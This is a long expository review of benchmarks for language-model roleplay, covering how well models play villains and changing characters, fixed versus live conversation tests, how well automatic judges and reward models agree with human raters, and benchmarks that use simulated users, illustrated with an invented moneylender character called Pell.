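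The benchmark's data don't support two other explanations for why models play villains badly. Rarity in novels doesn't explain the largest drop in scores, which comes with egoists, because egoists make up 27.5% of the full dataset, more than paragons at 23.6%. The number of listed traits a model could contradict doesn't explain egoists' low scores either, since villains have about 6.8 each and paragons 6.2, but egoists have only about 6.0.

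A more plausible alternative is that deceivers are harder to play. Francis Begbie, the violent brawler in *Trainspotting*, had a penalty of only 1.29, while Kate in *East of Eden*, who is cold and manipulative, had 3.70. A liar's lines have to mislead another character and serve a hidden aim, while an angry man can just say what he feels. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training punishes deceptive language more than aggression, which would produce the same difference. Explicit reasoning didn't improve the villain scores, which counts slightly against the difficulty explanation. When they turned it on in seven models that allow it, the average score went from 2.59 to 2.57.

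The raters may also be at fault, since they are language models themselves and could wrongly rate a liar's feigned warmth as a lapse in character. Yi and colleagues report no human check of the ratings. They also didn't compare the same model with and without safety training, which would test their explanation much more directly, so the cause of the decline in rated fidelity is less certain than the decline itself.

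Benchmarks also differ on whether a good-natured villain counts as a failure. For CharacterBench's morality robustness dimension, Zhou and colleagues wrote immoral traits into character cards and gave higher marks to replies that stayed moral. All 18 models averaged at least 4.5 out of 5. A model that refused to let a bigoted character express bigotry would gain points on this dimension and could lose them on Moral RolePlay. The CharacterBench dimension measures compliance with a platform limit, while Moral RolePlay measures fidelity to the role, so a developer who wants convincing villains needs both scores.

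### Characters who are supposed to change

A scorer that compares every reply with one fixed description can also penalise good acting. Pell's card allows him to forgive the debt once the player has found the second ledger, but a score for consistency with his earlier behaviour would be higher if he kept demanding his forty crowns.

ARCANE avoids this problem by using separate reference answers for each phase of the story. To build them, Song and colleagues had language models read each novel chapter by chapter and propose changes in a character's values, motives or relationships. For the five novels in the main test, three human annotators checked 223 proposed changes, and the researchers kept the 205 that at least two annotators accepted. The resulting test has 1,754 scenarios.

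The judge scores the character's action and reasoning against the reference answer, and also scores whether the action would follow from the reference reasoning. These three scores are given separately for each phase, so a Harry Potter who hesitates over his former bully's request at every point in the story could earn some credit each time without ever changing. Song and colleagues therefore added a fourth score, where the judge reads the replies from all phases together and checks whether the character changes in the right direction.

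An outline of the character's development helped most where the novel offered no scene to copy. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it raised the overall score over the next best kind of background by 0.5 points for scenarios taken straight from the book, 5.2 points for new situations in the book's world, and 7.7 points for situations outside that world, such as the former bully asking for help.

Much of this benefit came from telling the model which phase the character was in. Song and colleagues cut the outline to about a fortieth of its length, leaving little more than the name of each change and a label for the current phase. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-32B still scored within 2.6 points of their full-outline results. Qwen3-32B did no better with the outline of another character from the same novel than with no outline. A model can therefore play a character badly because it fails to track the story,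 even when it has good information about the character.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that their account of a character's development isn't the only defensible one. Two readers of *Anna Karenina* may disagree about when Anna changes, or whether she does, and a model that follows a reading that differs from theirs will lose points. Neighbouring phases can also call for similar behaviour, so they flagged scenarios where the reference answers weren't clearly different but kept them in the test.

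Live roleplay makes the problem harder because there is no novel to define the character's next phase. Suppose a player is kind to Pell for eighty turns and he begins to soften. The player's kindness may have changed him, or the model may have slipped back into its usual politeness. Pell's words could be identical in both cases, so a scorer has to check the earlier turns for something that would have changed him. ARCANE doesn't test this because the model answers each question separately, without a conversation in which the character could change.

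### What changes when the conversation is live

Fixed items make comparisons more precise, because an item that is hard for one model is often hard for another. Suppose each model's scores vary from item to item with a standard deviation of 1, and r is the correlation between two models' scores on the same items. With n items, the standard error of the difference between their averages is:

> √(2 × (1 − r) / n)

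CharacterBench's test set has 250 items for boundary consistency. Suppose two models answer all of them, their item scores have a correlation of 0.6, and each model's scores have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the difference between their mean scores would then be about 0.057. If each model had its own random set of 250 items, the correlation would be 0 and the standard error about 0.089, so each model would need 625 items to match the precision of the shared test. A developer can also rerun a fixed test after every training update without recruiting anyone. However, published items can end up in training data, as the SWE-bench tasks did.

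A fixed history also gives a model earlier replies that it might never have written. Xiang and colleagues measured the effect by running RMTBench on five models in two ways. Each model continued from its own earlier replies in the normal version and from ChatGPT-4o's replies in the other. Using ChatGPT-4o's replies raised scores by about 4 points out of 100 on average, and Xiang and colleagues suggest that the models were copying these good examples.

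The weaker models gained most, so the borrowed replies also made the models look more alike. Averaged over English and Chinese, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about 1 point and Qwen2.5-7B about 7. The gap between them shrank from 12.7 points to 7.2. A fixed-history test could therefore mislead a developer choosing a small model for a companion app.

Some models got worse as the conversation went on when the history contained their own replies. Given the same prewritten user messages, Qwen2.5-7B fell from an average of 74.4 on its first reply to 57.2 on its twenty-eighth, while ChatGPT-4o rose from 77.4 to 79.7. Xiang and colleagues made each long conversation by joining four shorter dialogues, and the resulting abrupt changes of subject may explain some of the decline.

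Zhou and colleagues checked whether rankings from fixed tests agree with people's ratings after live conversations. Ten annotators each talked in Chinese to ten models playing two characters, for at least 20 turns, and then rated the models. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.73 for CharacterBench, 0.38 for the multiple-choice test SocialBench, and 0.21 for CharacterEval. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.

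This suggests that a fixed test can predict which models people will like, but the evidence is weak. With only ten models, the 95% interval around 0.73 is roughly 0.2 to 0.9 by the usual approximation. CharacterBench's judge was trained on replies from seven of the ten models, which may have given the benchmark an advantage over the other two.

The annotators could also respond to what each character said, which a prewritten user can't do. If Pell forgives the debt in his second reply, a live player might thank him, suspect a trick or ask about the ledger. A prewritten user would still beg for another week to pay, because that is the next line in the script.

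## Agreement between human raters and automatic judges

Language models produced many of the scores in the fixed benchmarks, so the rankings are only as reliable as those models' judgments. Researchers test a judge on questions with known answers, or on replies that people have scored, and measure how often it agrees with those answers or scores. The results range from no better than guessing to nearly as good as a second human rater. Much of that variation comes from which test items and statistic researchers choose.

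### Working out who is speaking

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind CharacterBench, tested in *PersonaEval* whether a model can identify who is speaking, which is a simpler task than judging quality. The model reads a line from a named character, a reply from an unnamed one, and profiles of four candidates. It divides its confidence among the candidates and is correct if the right one gets the largest share. Zhou and colleagues call this a precondition for judging roleplay, because a judge that attributes a line to the wrong character will also praise or blame the wrong one. An advantage of the test is that the source text determines the correct answer, so scoring doesn't depend on taste.

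Most of the 28,565 items come from English novels, while 1,658 come from Chinese scripts and 699 from a video series in which experts explain a subject to listeners ranging from a child to a fellow expert. For the novels and scripts, the researchers chose wrong candidates whose profiles resembled the right one. They also discarded very short replies and every item on which one model, Qwen-max, was more than 50% confident in the right answer. The accuracies therefore measure performance on hard cases, and a judge would do better on ordinary dialogue.

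Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 68.8%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.8%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62.0%, GPT-4.1 58.2%, GPT-4o 40.9% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 33.4%. Twenty students averaged 90.8%, but they answered only 50 items, all of which DeepSeek-R1 had got wrong with high confidence. The students and Gemini answered different sets of questions, so the size of the 22-point gap between them means little. Still, the students' result shows that a strong model of the time was confidently wrong on many items that people find easy.

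In one of these easy items, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand how important something is, and then speaks. An unnamed character replies that Harry is getting obsessed with Malfoy. In the novel, this character is Ron, but a June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a probability of 75% and Ron 10%, explaining that the reply was too measured for Ron. A judge with this idea of Ron could mark down J. K. Rowling's own dialogue as out of character.

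Some items are themselves flawed. In one, the task is to identify who replied to Huckleberry Finn, and the four candidates include both "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn". DeepSeek-V3 split its confidence evenly between these two, although Huck had just spoken and the answer was Tom Sawyer. This is a bad mistake by the model, but the item is also at fault for listing the same character twice. In an example from *A Storm of Swords*, Tywin Lannister is marked as correct, but according to the accompanying analysis, only his son Tyrion fits. That may be an error in the write-up, but if the answer key contains similar errors, even a perfect judge would score below 100%.

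Training in step-by-step reasoning helped most. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 54.0%, compared with 37.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, which is the same size but lacks that training. Putting five worked examples in the prompt also helped, raising DeepSeek-V3's score on the novels from 43.3% to 54.1%. Majority voting over several answers from the same model made almost no difference, as one would expect if the model repeats its mistakes.

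Fine-tuning for roleplay made ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro a worse judge. The standard version scored 44.9% on the novels and 47.6% on the scripts, while the version tuned to play characters scored 38.7% and 34.1%. A good roleplay model therefore won't necessarily be a good judge.

Zhou and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and scores were already rising quickly. DeepSeek-V3 gained five points between its December 2024 and March 2025 versions. The 68.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to the judges available in late 2026.

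Speaker identification may also matter less than the word "precondition" suggests. Benchmark transcripts usually label each speaker, so the judge only has to decide whether a line suits that character, or which of two lines suits them better.

### Choosing the better of two replies

Each item in RoleRMBench, by Ding and colleagues, contains a character card, a conversation and two possible next replies. A scorer is correct if it gives the higher score to the reply that the annotators preferred, so guessing gives 50% pairwise agreement.

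The material comes from the datasets CoSER, CharacterBench, CharacterEval and RoleMRC, the last of which tests whether characters follow instructions. According to Ding and colleagues, the better replies all began as lines people wrote for novels, films or television. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote competing replies where a dataset had none. It also reworded the human lines so a scorer couldn't pick them out by their style.

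DeepSeek removed pairs of replies that didn't fit the capability they were meant to test, such as a scene-change pair in which the scene never changes. Three annotators, each with at least a master's degree in language processing, compared the replies in the remaining pairs and settled disagreements by majority vote. Ding and colleagues tracked 1,000 pairs through this process and found that DeepSeek kept 713, of which the annotators kept only 172.

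The pairs cover seven capabilities:

- **Narrative:** introducing a story, moving it forward and working the user's ideas into it.
- **Scene transition:** changing the time or place smoothly.
- **Role consistency:** keeping the character's identity, tone and outlook, even when the user tries to derail it.
- **Instruction following:** carrying out a request that suits the character, or refusing it in character.
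- **Safety:** avoiding unsafe content without dropping the role.
- **Multi-turn coherence:** remembering and not contradicting earlier events.
- **Attractiveness:** holding the user's interest with expressive language, tension and emotion.

The table gives the average over all seven, along with results for three of them:

| Scorer | Type | Average | Role consistency | Safety | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
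| RoleRM | Reward model for roleplay | 88.3% | 80.3% | 91.5% | 88.2% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | General reward model | 70.6% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 69.1% | 66.9% | 78.8% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5 | LLM judge | 67.6% | 66.2% | 60.2% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 65.2% | 65.5% | 61.0% | 61.8% |
| CharacterRM | Reward model for roleplay | 61.1% | 56.3% | 52.5% | 55.9% |
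| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | General reward model | 47.2% | 39.4% | 69.5% | 45.6% |

Ding and colleagues tested each LLM judge in two ways, asking it either to pick the better reply or to rate each reply separately. They reported whichever accuracy was higher, which gave the judges a small advantage. GPT-5 still did no better than the older GPT-4o.

The published percentages are consistent with a test set of about 431 pairs, with 50 to 71 for each capability. At that size, the margin of error is about 4 points for an average near 70% and about 11 points for a score on a single capability. The scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5 are therefore too close to that of the best general reward model to rank them against it, and the weakest scorer's 47% could be the result of guessing.

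CharacterRM, the reward model that came with CharacterEval, did worse on RoleRMBench than most of the general models, even though its developers built it for roleplay. Much of the benchmark's source material is in English, which may have put CharacterRM at a disadvantage because CharacterEval is a Chinese benchmark.

The 17 existing reward models averaged only 57% on role consistency, their lowest result for any capability, even though the character card is in the prompt. They averaged 60% on narrative and 65% on safety. Role consistency was also RoleRM's weakest capability. These averages rest on few pairs, and the consistency pairs may be harder, but the results don't support the idea that scorers fail only on matters of taste.

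Two LLM judges took both this test and PersonaEval, and they ranked in a different order on each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 21 points better than GPT-4o at identifying speakers but 4 points worse at choosing replies. The 4-point difference is within the margin of error, and two models are too few to settle whether a judge must be able to identify speakers to choose replies well. But GPT-4o failed most of PersonaEval's hard items and still chose between replies about as well as any general scorer in the table, which is hard to reconcile with a strict requirement.

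### Training a scorer on ranked replies

Ding and colleagues trained a reward model, RoleRM, for this purpose. They collected rankings from about 35,000 conversations. For a given message, models wrote five candidate replies, and an annotator ranked them, following guidelines to pick the best and worst first and then place the rest. Ranking needs no fixed scale, so it avoids the problem that an annotator who scores each reply may be stricter on some days than others.

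The researchers turned the rankings into pairs in three ways. For five replies ranked A to E, they could use:

- **Neighbours only:** A over B, B over C, and so on, which gives 4 pairs.
- **Best and worst:** A over every other reply and every other reply over E, which gives 7 pairs.
- **All combinations:** 10 pairs.

Ding and colleagues trained a model on each set of pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. Training on neighbour pairs alone never stabilised, while the other two sets worked better. They attribute the failure to weak and inconsistent signals from replies that differ only slightly. An annotator's ranking is also least reliable for such replies. If two adjacent replies are about equally good, another annotator might easily swap them, which would reverse a quarter of the neighbour pairs from that ranking.

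Cleaner labels improved the results further. The team removed uncertain pairs, then had several experts recheck the best and worst replies in the doubtful groups and discard the cases they couldn't decide. For the final model, the team combined about 205,000 human-labelled pairs with 50,000 dialogue samples from existing roleplay datasets and more than 100,000 general preference pairs. The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is small by current standards.

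RoleRM reached 88.3%. Ding and colleagues describe this as a gain of over 24%, which is relative to 70.6%; the difference is 17.7 percentage points. By the 2p − 1 formula, the share of a perfect scorer's gain would rise from 41% to 77%.

It is unclear how much of this lead would remain outside the benchmark. The researchers kept the training and test items separate, but both come from the same four datasets, and RoleRM's annotators ranked replies by the same seven capabilities that the test measures. Part of the training data also pairs original dialogue with generated alternatives. If the rewording left any trace of which reply came from a human author, RoleRM could have learned to recognise it, whereas the general scorers were not trained on these pairs.

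The annotators' guidelines contain preferences that users may not share, such as penalising wordy replies, typically those over about 80 words. Someone who likes Pell to spend three paragraphs counting the coins would disagree with these annotators, and probably with RoleRM. RoleRM's score shows that a small model can learn one team's standard well. To find out whether users share that standard, researchers would need new conversations and ratings from people who use roleplay apps.

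### High correlations and good replies

*From Facts to Insights* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports much closer agreement between an automatic judge and human raters. It studies whether a character can give its own interpretation of events from earlier in a long conversation. In one example, Ms Zhang has missed choir because of tuberculosis treatment, and her neighbours have been avoiding her. A counsellor character should conclude that she now stays away from community events because she fears stigma, not because she is still ill.

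GPT-5.1 scores each reply from 1 to 5 on information, logic, character consistency and attractiveness. To check its scores, two annotators scored replies to 200 queries. GPT-5.1's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with one annotator's and 0.84 with the other's, nearly as high as the 0.88 between the two annotators.

The judge and the annotators also saw a reference answer for every query, so part of their task was to compare the reply with it. This makes agreement easier and suits a test about interpreting known facts, but a judge of live roleplay has no reference answer.

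The 0.83 and the 70% from RoleRMBench are closer than they look. If two scorers' ratings follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the chance that they put two random replies in the same order is:

> agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

For r = 0.83, this gives 81%, while 70% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59. The formula is only approximate for a five-point scale, but it suggests a gap of about 11 points between the two studies. Some of that gap may arise because a high correlation is easier to achieve when some replies are terrible.

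In this invented example, a person and a judge score six of Pell's replies from 1 to 10 after the player brings half the money:

| Pell's reply | Person | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Says that he is an AI model | 1 | 1 |
| Offers to go to the bank by steam train | 2 | 2 |
| Forgives the whole debt | 3 | 3 |
| Counts the coins twice and names the next date | 7 | 9 |
| Asks fondly after the player's mother, then counts | 8 | 8 |
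| Pockets one coin for his trouble and calls the payment short | 9 | 7 |

The correlation is 0.93, higher than in the study by Zhang and colleagues, and the judge orders 12 of the 15 pairs correctly. But the three pairs it gets wrong are all the pairs of good replies, so it ranks the good replies in exactly the reverse order. The correlation is still high because the gap between good and bad replies is much larger than the differences among the good ones.

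Whether this matters depends on how the judge is used. It would be excellent at catching replies in which Pell breaks character. But if a developer used it to train a model that already writes only replies like the last three, training would favour the one the person liked least.

The correlation can mislead even if the judge ranks good replies at random rather than in reverse. Suppose its scores match human ratings on a reply's rough level but vary randomly within each level, with the same spread as the human ratings. If differences between levels account for 83% of the variation, the correlation would still be 0.83. A researcher can test for this by calculating agreement separately for pairs of good replies to the same message.

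Zhang and colleagues needed their judge to make fairly fine distinctions. The average scores of the 11 systems ranged from 3.76 to 4.16, and the eight existing memory systems all fell between 3.94 and 4.01. Averaging over many queries cancels random errors, so a judge that is unreliable on single replies can still compare systems. But averaging doesn't cancel a consistent preference for a certain style. The risk of such a preference was greater here because GPT-5.1 had also supplied the training reward for the system that came first.

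As a further check, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro score three of the systems and found over 99% agreement with GPT-5.1. But they compared each judge's average scores for a system, so the judges could disagree about individual replies and still reach 99%. Even GPT-5.1's scores for the worst and best systems agree at 89% by this calculation. Both judges also ranked the three systems in the same order, with similar gaps between them, which is more informative than the 99% figure.

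### A statistic that flatters the judge

*PsyMem* (Cheng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes characters by 26 psychological indicators, such as extraversion and how they handle conflict. GPT-4o rates how a model's character comes across on these indicators. The paper reports cosine similarities of 0.96 to 0.98 between GPT-4o's ratings and human ratings, where 1 is the maximum.

For two lists of scores x and y, cosine similarity is:

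> cosine = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

Unlike correlation, cosine similarity doesn't subtract each scorer's average first. Since all the scores are positive, even unrelated lists look similar. Suppose two scorers independently choose random whole numbers from 1 to 5. The average product of their scores is 3 × 3 = 9, and the average square is (1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25) / 5 = 11, so over a long list the cosine similarity is about 9/11, or 0.82. The correlation would be about zero.

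In the study by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-4o's scores had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.98 with those of the human raters. The two may well have agreed closely, but this is weak evidence of it unless we know how widely the scores varied. If both scorers chose randomly among 3, 4 and 5, the cosine similarity would still be 0.96.

### What disappears with the disputed pairs

Test designers often remove pairs on which people disagree, because a scorer can't be right or wrong about a pair without a settled answer. But the test then measures only how well the scorer matches human judgment on pairs where people agree.

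Suppose a set contains 100 pairs of replies. In 40 of them, one reply has an obvious fault, and 95% of people prefer the other. In the remaining 60, both replies are good and people split 60/40. Two randomly chosen people would agree on about 67% of the pairs.

Now the designer asks three people about each pair and keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. About 34 of the obvious pairs survive, but only about 17 of the split ones, so the filter removes most of the cases that needed taste. Two new people would agree on 78% of the remaining pairs, although nobody's taste has changed. A judge that spots every obvious fault and guesses at random on the others would rise from 70% accuracy to about 84% without getting any better at judging.

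RoleRMBench's filter doesn't require all three annotators to agree, but its rule against pairs that trade one quality for another also removes disputed choices. The filter removed 541 pairs, most of those that reached the annotators. Some of these had invalid replies, so the count doesn't measure how often taste was the reason for removal.

DeepSeek's rewording of the human-written lines also reduced the disagreement rate from 14.2% to 2.8%. Ding and colleagues explain that annotators had sometimes preferred the generated reply because the original line looked less polished or had denser narration. They treat these differences as a distraction from the content, which is reasonable if the aim is to stop scorers from recognising the source. In roleplay, though, the manner of speech is part of the character. If a rewording turned Pell's short sentences into fluent prose, annotators might agree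 more easily about a reply that sounded less like him.

Removing uncertain pairs helped Ding and colleagues train a more stable reward model, but a test could keep the disputed pairs and publish how each annotator voted. It could report accuracy on the clear cases and, separately, how well a scorer predicts the split on the disputed ones. For the two hostile denials, a prediction of 60/40 would earn credit, while a prediction of 95/5 would lose points even if it favored the more popular reply.

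## Conversations with simulated users

In a fixed-history test, the character lines given to a model influence what it writes next, as the comparison on RMTBench showed. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this influence in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, using five real roleplay conversations of more than 20 rounds. They kept the user's messages and the plot events but rewrote the character's lines in two versions, one in specific, natural language and the other in generic, repetitive language. Four models then wrote the next reply at 20 points in each conversation, and an LLM judge scored the replies from 1 to 5.

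The replies averaged 4.64 after the better lines and 4.30 after the worse ones. The original conversations averaged 4.43, so Zhu and colleagues report that good histories raise scores by about 0.21 and bad ones lower them by about 0.13. However, that baseline is a single set of 100 replies rather than one set from each of the four models. GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 above it even after the worse lines, so these differences reflect the model's ability as well as the history. The 0.33 gap between the two rewrites is stronger evidence, because the same models replied to both.

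Some models depended on the history much more than others. GPT-5.1's score fell by only 0.10 points when the better lines were replaced with the worse ones, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell by 0.57. The change in history alone therefore widened GPT-5.1's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro from 0.37 points to 0.84.

The judge might have scored the replies differently only because of the quality of the text above them. To check, Zhu and colleagues showed it each reply with the other history. Replies that models had written after the good history scored 0.49 higher on average, whichever history the judge saw, so the history had changed what the models wrote. Showing the judge the good history lowered scores by 0.16, probably because a dull reply looks worse after vivid ones.

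A test can let each model write all of the character's lines, as RMTBench does, so that the model never has to build on character lines it didn't write. Replacing RMTBench's prewritten user messages with a user simulator would also let the user respond to what the character says.

### Early tests with a simulated user

*PingPong* (Gusev, 2024) uses separate models for each role. The "player" receives a character card and speaks as the character. The "interrogator" receives a situation and acts as the user, without seeing the card. Two judges then score each reply for staying in character, entertainment and fluency. In an earlier version, one model acted as both user and judge and could see the card. Gusev considered this unrealistic because users often don't know everything about a character. If the simulated user talking to Pell had read his card, it could ask about the second ledger before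 anyone had mentioned it.

Eight characters in eight situations give 64 conversations per model, for less than $3. The interrogator writes new lines each time, so a model can't have memorised them. Five people also scored 250 samples in English and 265 in Russian. The judges' combined scores had a rank correlation with theirs of 0.60 in English and 0.61 in Russian. But the ten best models in English scored between 4.50 and 4.65 out of 5, too close to rank most neighbouring models with confidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first even though 28% of its conversations contained a refusal.

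*DMT-RoleBench* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) controls the simulated user more tightly. Each of its 996 test items sets a topic and a purpose, such as finding out where the character's knowledge ends. GPT-4 Turbo then writes each question based on the conversation so far. A judge model marks each reply as good or bad on several qualities.

All seven models scored lower as the conversations grew longer. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that performance degrades, but their scoring rule would produce a decline even if it didn't. For most qualities, one bad reply makes every later point in the conversation count as bad, so the score can never recover. A model with a constant 2% chance of a bad reply would score 98% after one reply, 82% after ten and 67% after twenty. Yuan and colleagues chose the rule because a bad reply often makes a user leave. The score is a reasonable estimate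 of how long a conversation stays free of faults, but it can't show whether faults become more frequent.

### MiniMax's search for errors

MiniMax's Role-Play Bench uses 100-turn conversations. Its judge looks for errors rather than perfect replies because the company believes people agree more easily about errors than about good replies.

MiniMax drew 100 character settings in Chinese and 100 in English from a library of more than a million prompts, and its staff wrote scenarios around them. The model under test plays both the character and the user, a method known as self-play. It does this three times for each setting, and the judge scores only the character's lines. The table gives the main kinds of error, with invented examples:

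| Dimension | Error | How Pell might make it |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | Repetition, mixed languages or broken formatting | He opens nine replies in a row by counting coins |
| Worlds | Confused people or contradicted facts | He mistakes the player for his nephew |
| Worlds | Breaking the rules of the setting | He offers to send for the money by telegraph |
| Stories | A plot that repeats or stands still | He demands money, hears an excuse and leaves, five evenings running |
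| Stories | A change that nothing in the story explains | He forgives the debt because it is raining |
| User preferences | Speaking or acting for the user | He announces that the player has knelt and paid |
| User preferences | Ignoring the user | Asked about the ledger, he describes the harbour |
| User preferences | Leaving the user nothing to answer | His reply describes fog and stops |

MiniMax also scores how well a model balances safety rules with emotional interaction. Anyone can check the telegraph against Pell's card, but other items on the list involve taste. Five similar evenings might bore one player, while another enjoys the slow build-up of dread.

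MiniMax's own model, M2-her, came first overall and on Worlds. It did well on User Preferences but came fifth on Stories. MiniMax describes M2-her's style on Stories as plain and natural, and credits Gemini with a richer vocabulary, Claude with steadier plots and Doubao with more vivid expression. Most models got worse after turn 20, and their replies grew longer. M2-her's replies stayed short because MiniMax had optimised the model for brevity.

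First place is weaker evidence when a developer tests its own product. MiniMax chose the errors to count, took the settings from its own library and calibrated the judge to its internal standards. It also corrected many of the same errors in the model's training data. These choices may reflect knowledge of what users want, and MiniMax says the benchmark closely tracks performance in its app. But another company with different priorities could have built an equally sensible test with a different winner.

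Self-play could give M2-her a further advantage. The model already suggests replies to users in the app, so it has practice writing their side of the conversation, and a livelier simulated user gives the character more to respond to. MiniMax wrote prompts for the other models based on how its users behave. It also reports similar results when the same model played the user in every conversation, which makes this advantage less of a concern.

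### How PALATE models five people

Zhu and colleagues took a different approach in PALATE, a benchmark with simulated versions of five particular people. It works in five steps:

1. Five volunteers chatted with characters of their choice, all played by DeepSeek V4 Flash, and rated the replies from 1 to 5. This produced 5,133 labelled user turns, about 1,000 per person. The researchers set aside some complete conversations for testing.
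2. They trained one simulator per person from the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, using a method called LoRA that adjusts a small set of added weights. Each simulator learned to write that person's next message or to leave the conversation.
3. A language model read 50 rated exchanges from each person, including what they wrote next, and produced a personal rubric.
4. Each simulator talked with 16 models playing ten characters, twice per character, which makes 1,600 conversations.
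5. GPT-5.5 scored a sample of the replies against the personal rubric, with the simulated user's next message in view. It also scored the replies against a general rubric and each whole conversation against a session rubric.

The personal rubrics describe different tastes. The first user likes concrete progress and characters who take the initiative, while the second wants control over their own character and warmth that builds slowly through actions. If Pell pushed the second ledger across the desk in his third reply, the first user might be delighted and the second might feel that the story had skipped its best part.

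To test realism, Zhu and colleagues replayed conversations they had set aside. At each point, they showed an LLM judge the person's real message and the simulator's version, and asked which was real. If the imitation were perfect, the judge would choose the simulated message 50% of the time. It chose the trained simulators' messages 56% of the time on average. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the rate was 18% when the model was prompted to play the user and 24% when a written profile of the person was added. The rate for the untrained Qwen model was only 0.2%, which shows that the judge could spot a poor imitation and that training on the person's own messages clearly helped.

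Some users' results differed from the average. For the second user, the judge picked the simulator's message 68% of the time, perhaps because the simulated messages were more typical of that user than the real ones. Scores also varied with the judge. In a smaller comparison covering two of the users, the chosen training method scored 47% with GPT-5.5 as judge and 55% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Different users, different winners

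The table shows selected models' scores for each user, from 1 to 5, and their overall scores out of 100:

| Score | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3-Max | MiniMax M2-her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 4.18 | 4.04 | 4.35 | 4.23 | 4.37 | 3.31 |
| User 2 | 3.69 | 3.67 | 3.72 | 3.64 | 3.61 | 3.31 |
| User 3 | 4.13 | 4.10 | 4.19 | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
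| User 4 | 3.43 | 3.53 | 3.46 | 3.28 | 2.83 | 2.75 |
| User 5 | 3.84 | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.89 | 3.88 | 3.26 |
| General rubric | 4.73 | 4.57 | 4.50 | 4.53 | 4.28 | 3.30 |
| Session rubric | 4.18 | 4.32 | 4.02 | 3.85 | 3.42 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 85.1 | 84.8 | 82.9 | 81.5 | 76.3 | 62.3 |

Four models each came first for at least one of the five users, while GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score without coming first for any. Zhu and colleagues conclude that no single model is best for all five users, but the winning margins are only 0.01 to 0.07 points. Each personal score averages 40 replies. If those replies' scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference between two models would be about 0.11, larger than any of the margins. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also within 0.07 points of the leader for every user, so a developer who had to choose one model for all five would lose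 very little by choosing it.

Qwen3-Max's rankings are better evidence that users differ. It ranked first for the first user and second for the fifth, but 13th for the fourth, scoring 0.70 below the top model. The fourth user's rubric gives weight to restraint and to control over actions and facts. Qwen3-Max may have ranked 13th there because it tends to take over the user's actions instead of following them, a criterion on which it had one of the lowest scores on the general rubric.

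Rankings changed little when Zhu and colleagues repeated the conversations. When they had Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro rescore a sample, the resulting rankings correlated with GPT-5.5's at 0.91 and 0.92 for the personal scores, but only 0.70 and 0.53 for whole sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's first place on the session rubric is therefore less certain than the broad pattern of personal scores.

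### Agreement with the users' own ratings

A personal rubric is useful only if it predicts what its owner likes. Zhu and colleagues took pairs of replies from the conversations they had set aside, where the user had given the two replies different ratings, and checked whether each rubric put them in the same order. Both replies came from the same conversation. The averages over the five users were:

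| Rubric | Without the user's next message | With the user's next message |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| General | 48.0% | 50.7% |
| Reconstruction of MiniMax's dimensions | 46.7% | Not tested |

In the headline comparison, the personal rubric scores 61.3%, against 48.0% and 46.7% for the alternatives, but only the personal rubric had access to the user's next message. Without that message, it scores 55.1%, about 7 points above the general rubric. The 55.1% figure is the relevant one for a system that chooses a reply before sending it, because such a system can't know the user's reaction. By the 2p − 1 formula, a scorer with this accuracy would capture about 10% of the gain available from a perfect one.

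Agreement also varied between people. With the next message in view, the personal rubric reached 74% for the fourth user and 71% for the third, but only 53% to 54% for the other three. Those two users raised the average to 61.3%. For the second user, the general rubric without the next message did slightly better, at 57%.

These numbers are lower than the 70% that general scorers reached on RoleRMBench, but this task is harder because the replies answer different messages, one model wrote them all, and nobody removed the near-ties. The first user's average rating was 4.74 out of 5, so many of that person's pairs probably compare a reply rated 4 with one rated 5. If the same user rated the replies again a week later, the order might well reverse in some of those pairs.

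In PALATE's main test, the simulator writes the next message. Real reactions raised agreement by 6 points, but simulated ones may help less. If a simulated player praises Pell where the real person would have complained, the rubric will count the praise as evidence of a good reply.

### What this means for MiniMax's claim

The 46.7% result does not necessarily contradict MiniMax, even though a list of supposedly objective errors did no better than guessing. Zhu and colleagues built their reconstruction from six categories that MiniMax had published and used GPT-5.5 as the judge. MiniMax's own procedure splits long conversations into sections, samples several judgments and includes manual calibration. It compares different models over 100 turns, whereas Zhu and colleagues compared single replies by one model.

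Satisfaction also differs from the absence of error. Suppose that in one pair out of five, one reply contains an obvious mistake that the user dislikes, and that the other four pairs contain no such mistakes. A perfect error detector would get the first pair right and guess on the rest, for an agreement of 60% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). An error detector should therefore score only modestly when the model rarely makes mistakes. A score below 50% is a little worse than that, and could be due to chance or to the reconstruction penalising things these users enjoy.

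MiniMax's claim could therefore be true even if its categories are little help in predicting which of two competent replies a user will prefer. To test the claim directly, several people would have to mark errors in the same replies and, separately, say which replies they liked. If the claim is true, they should agree more about the errors than about their preferences.

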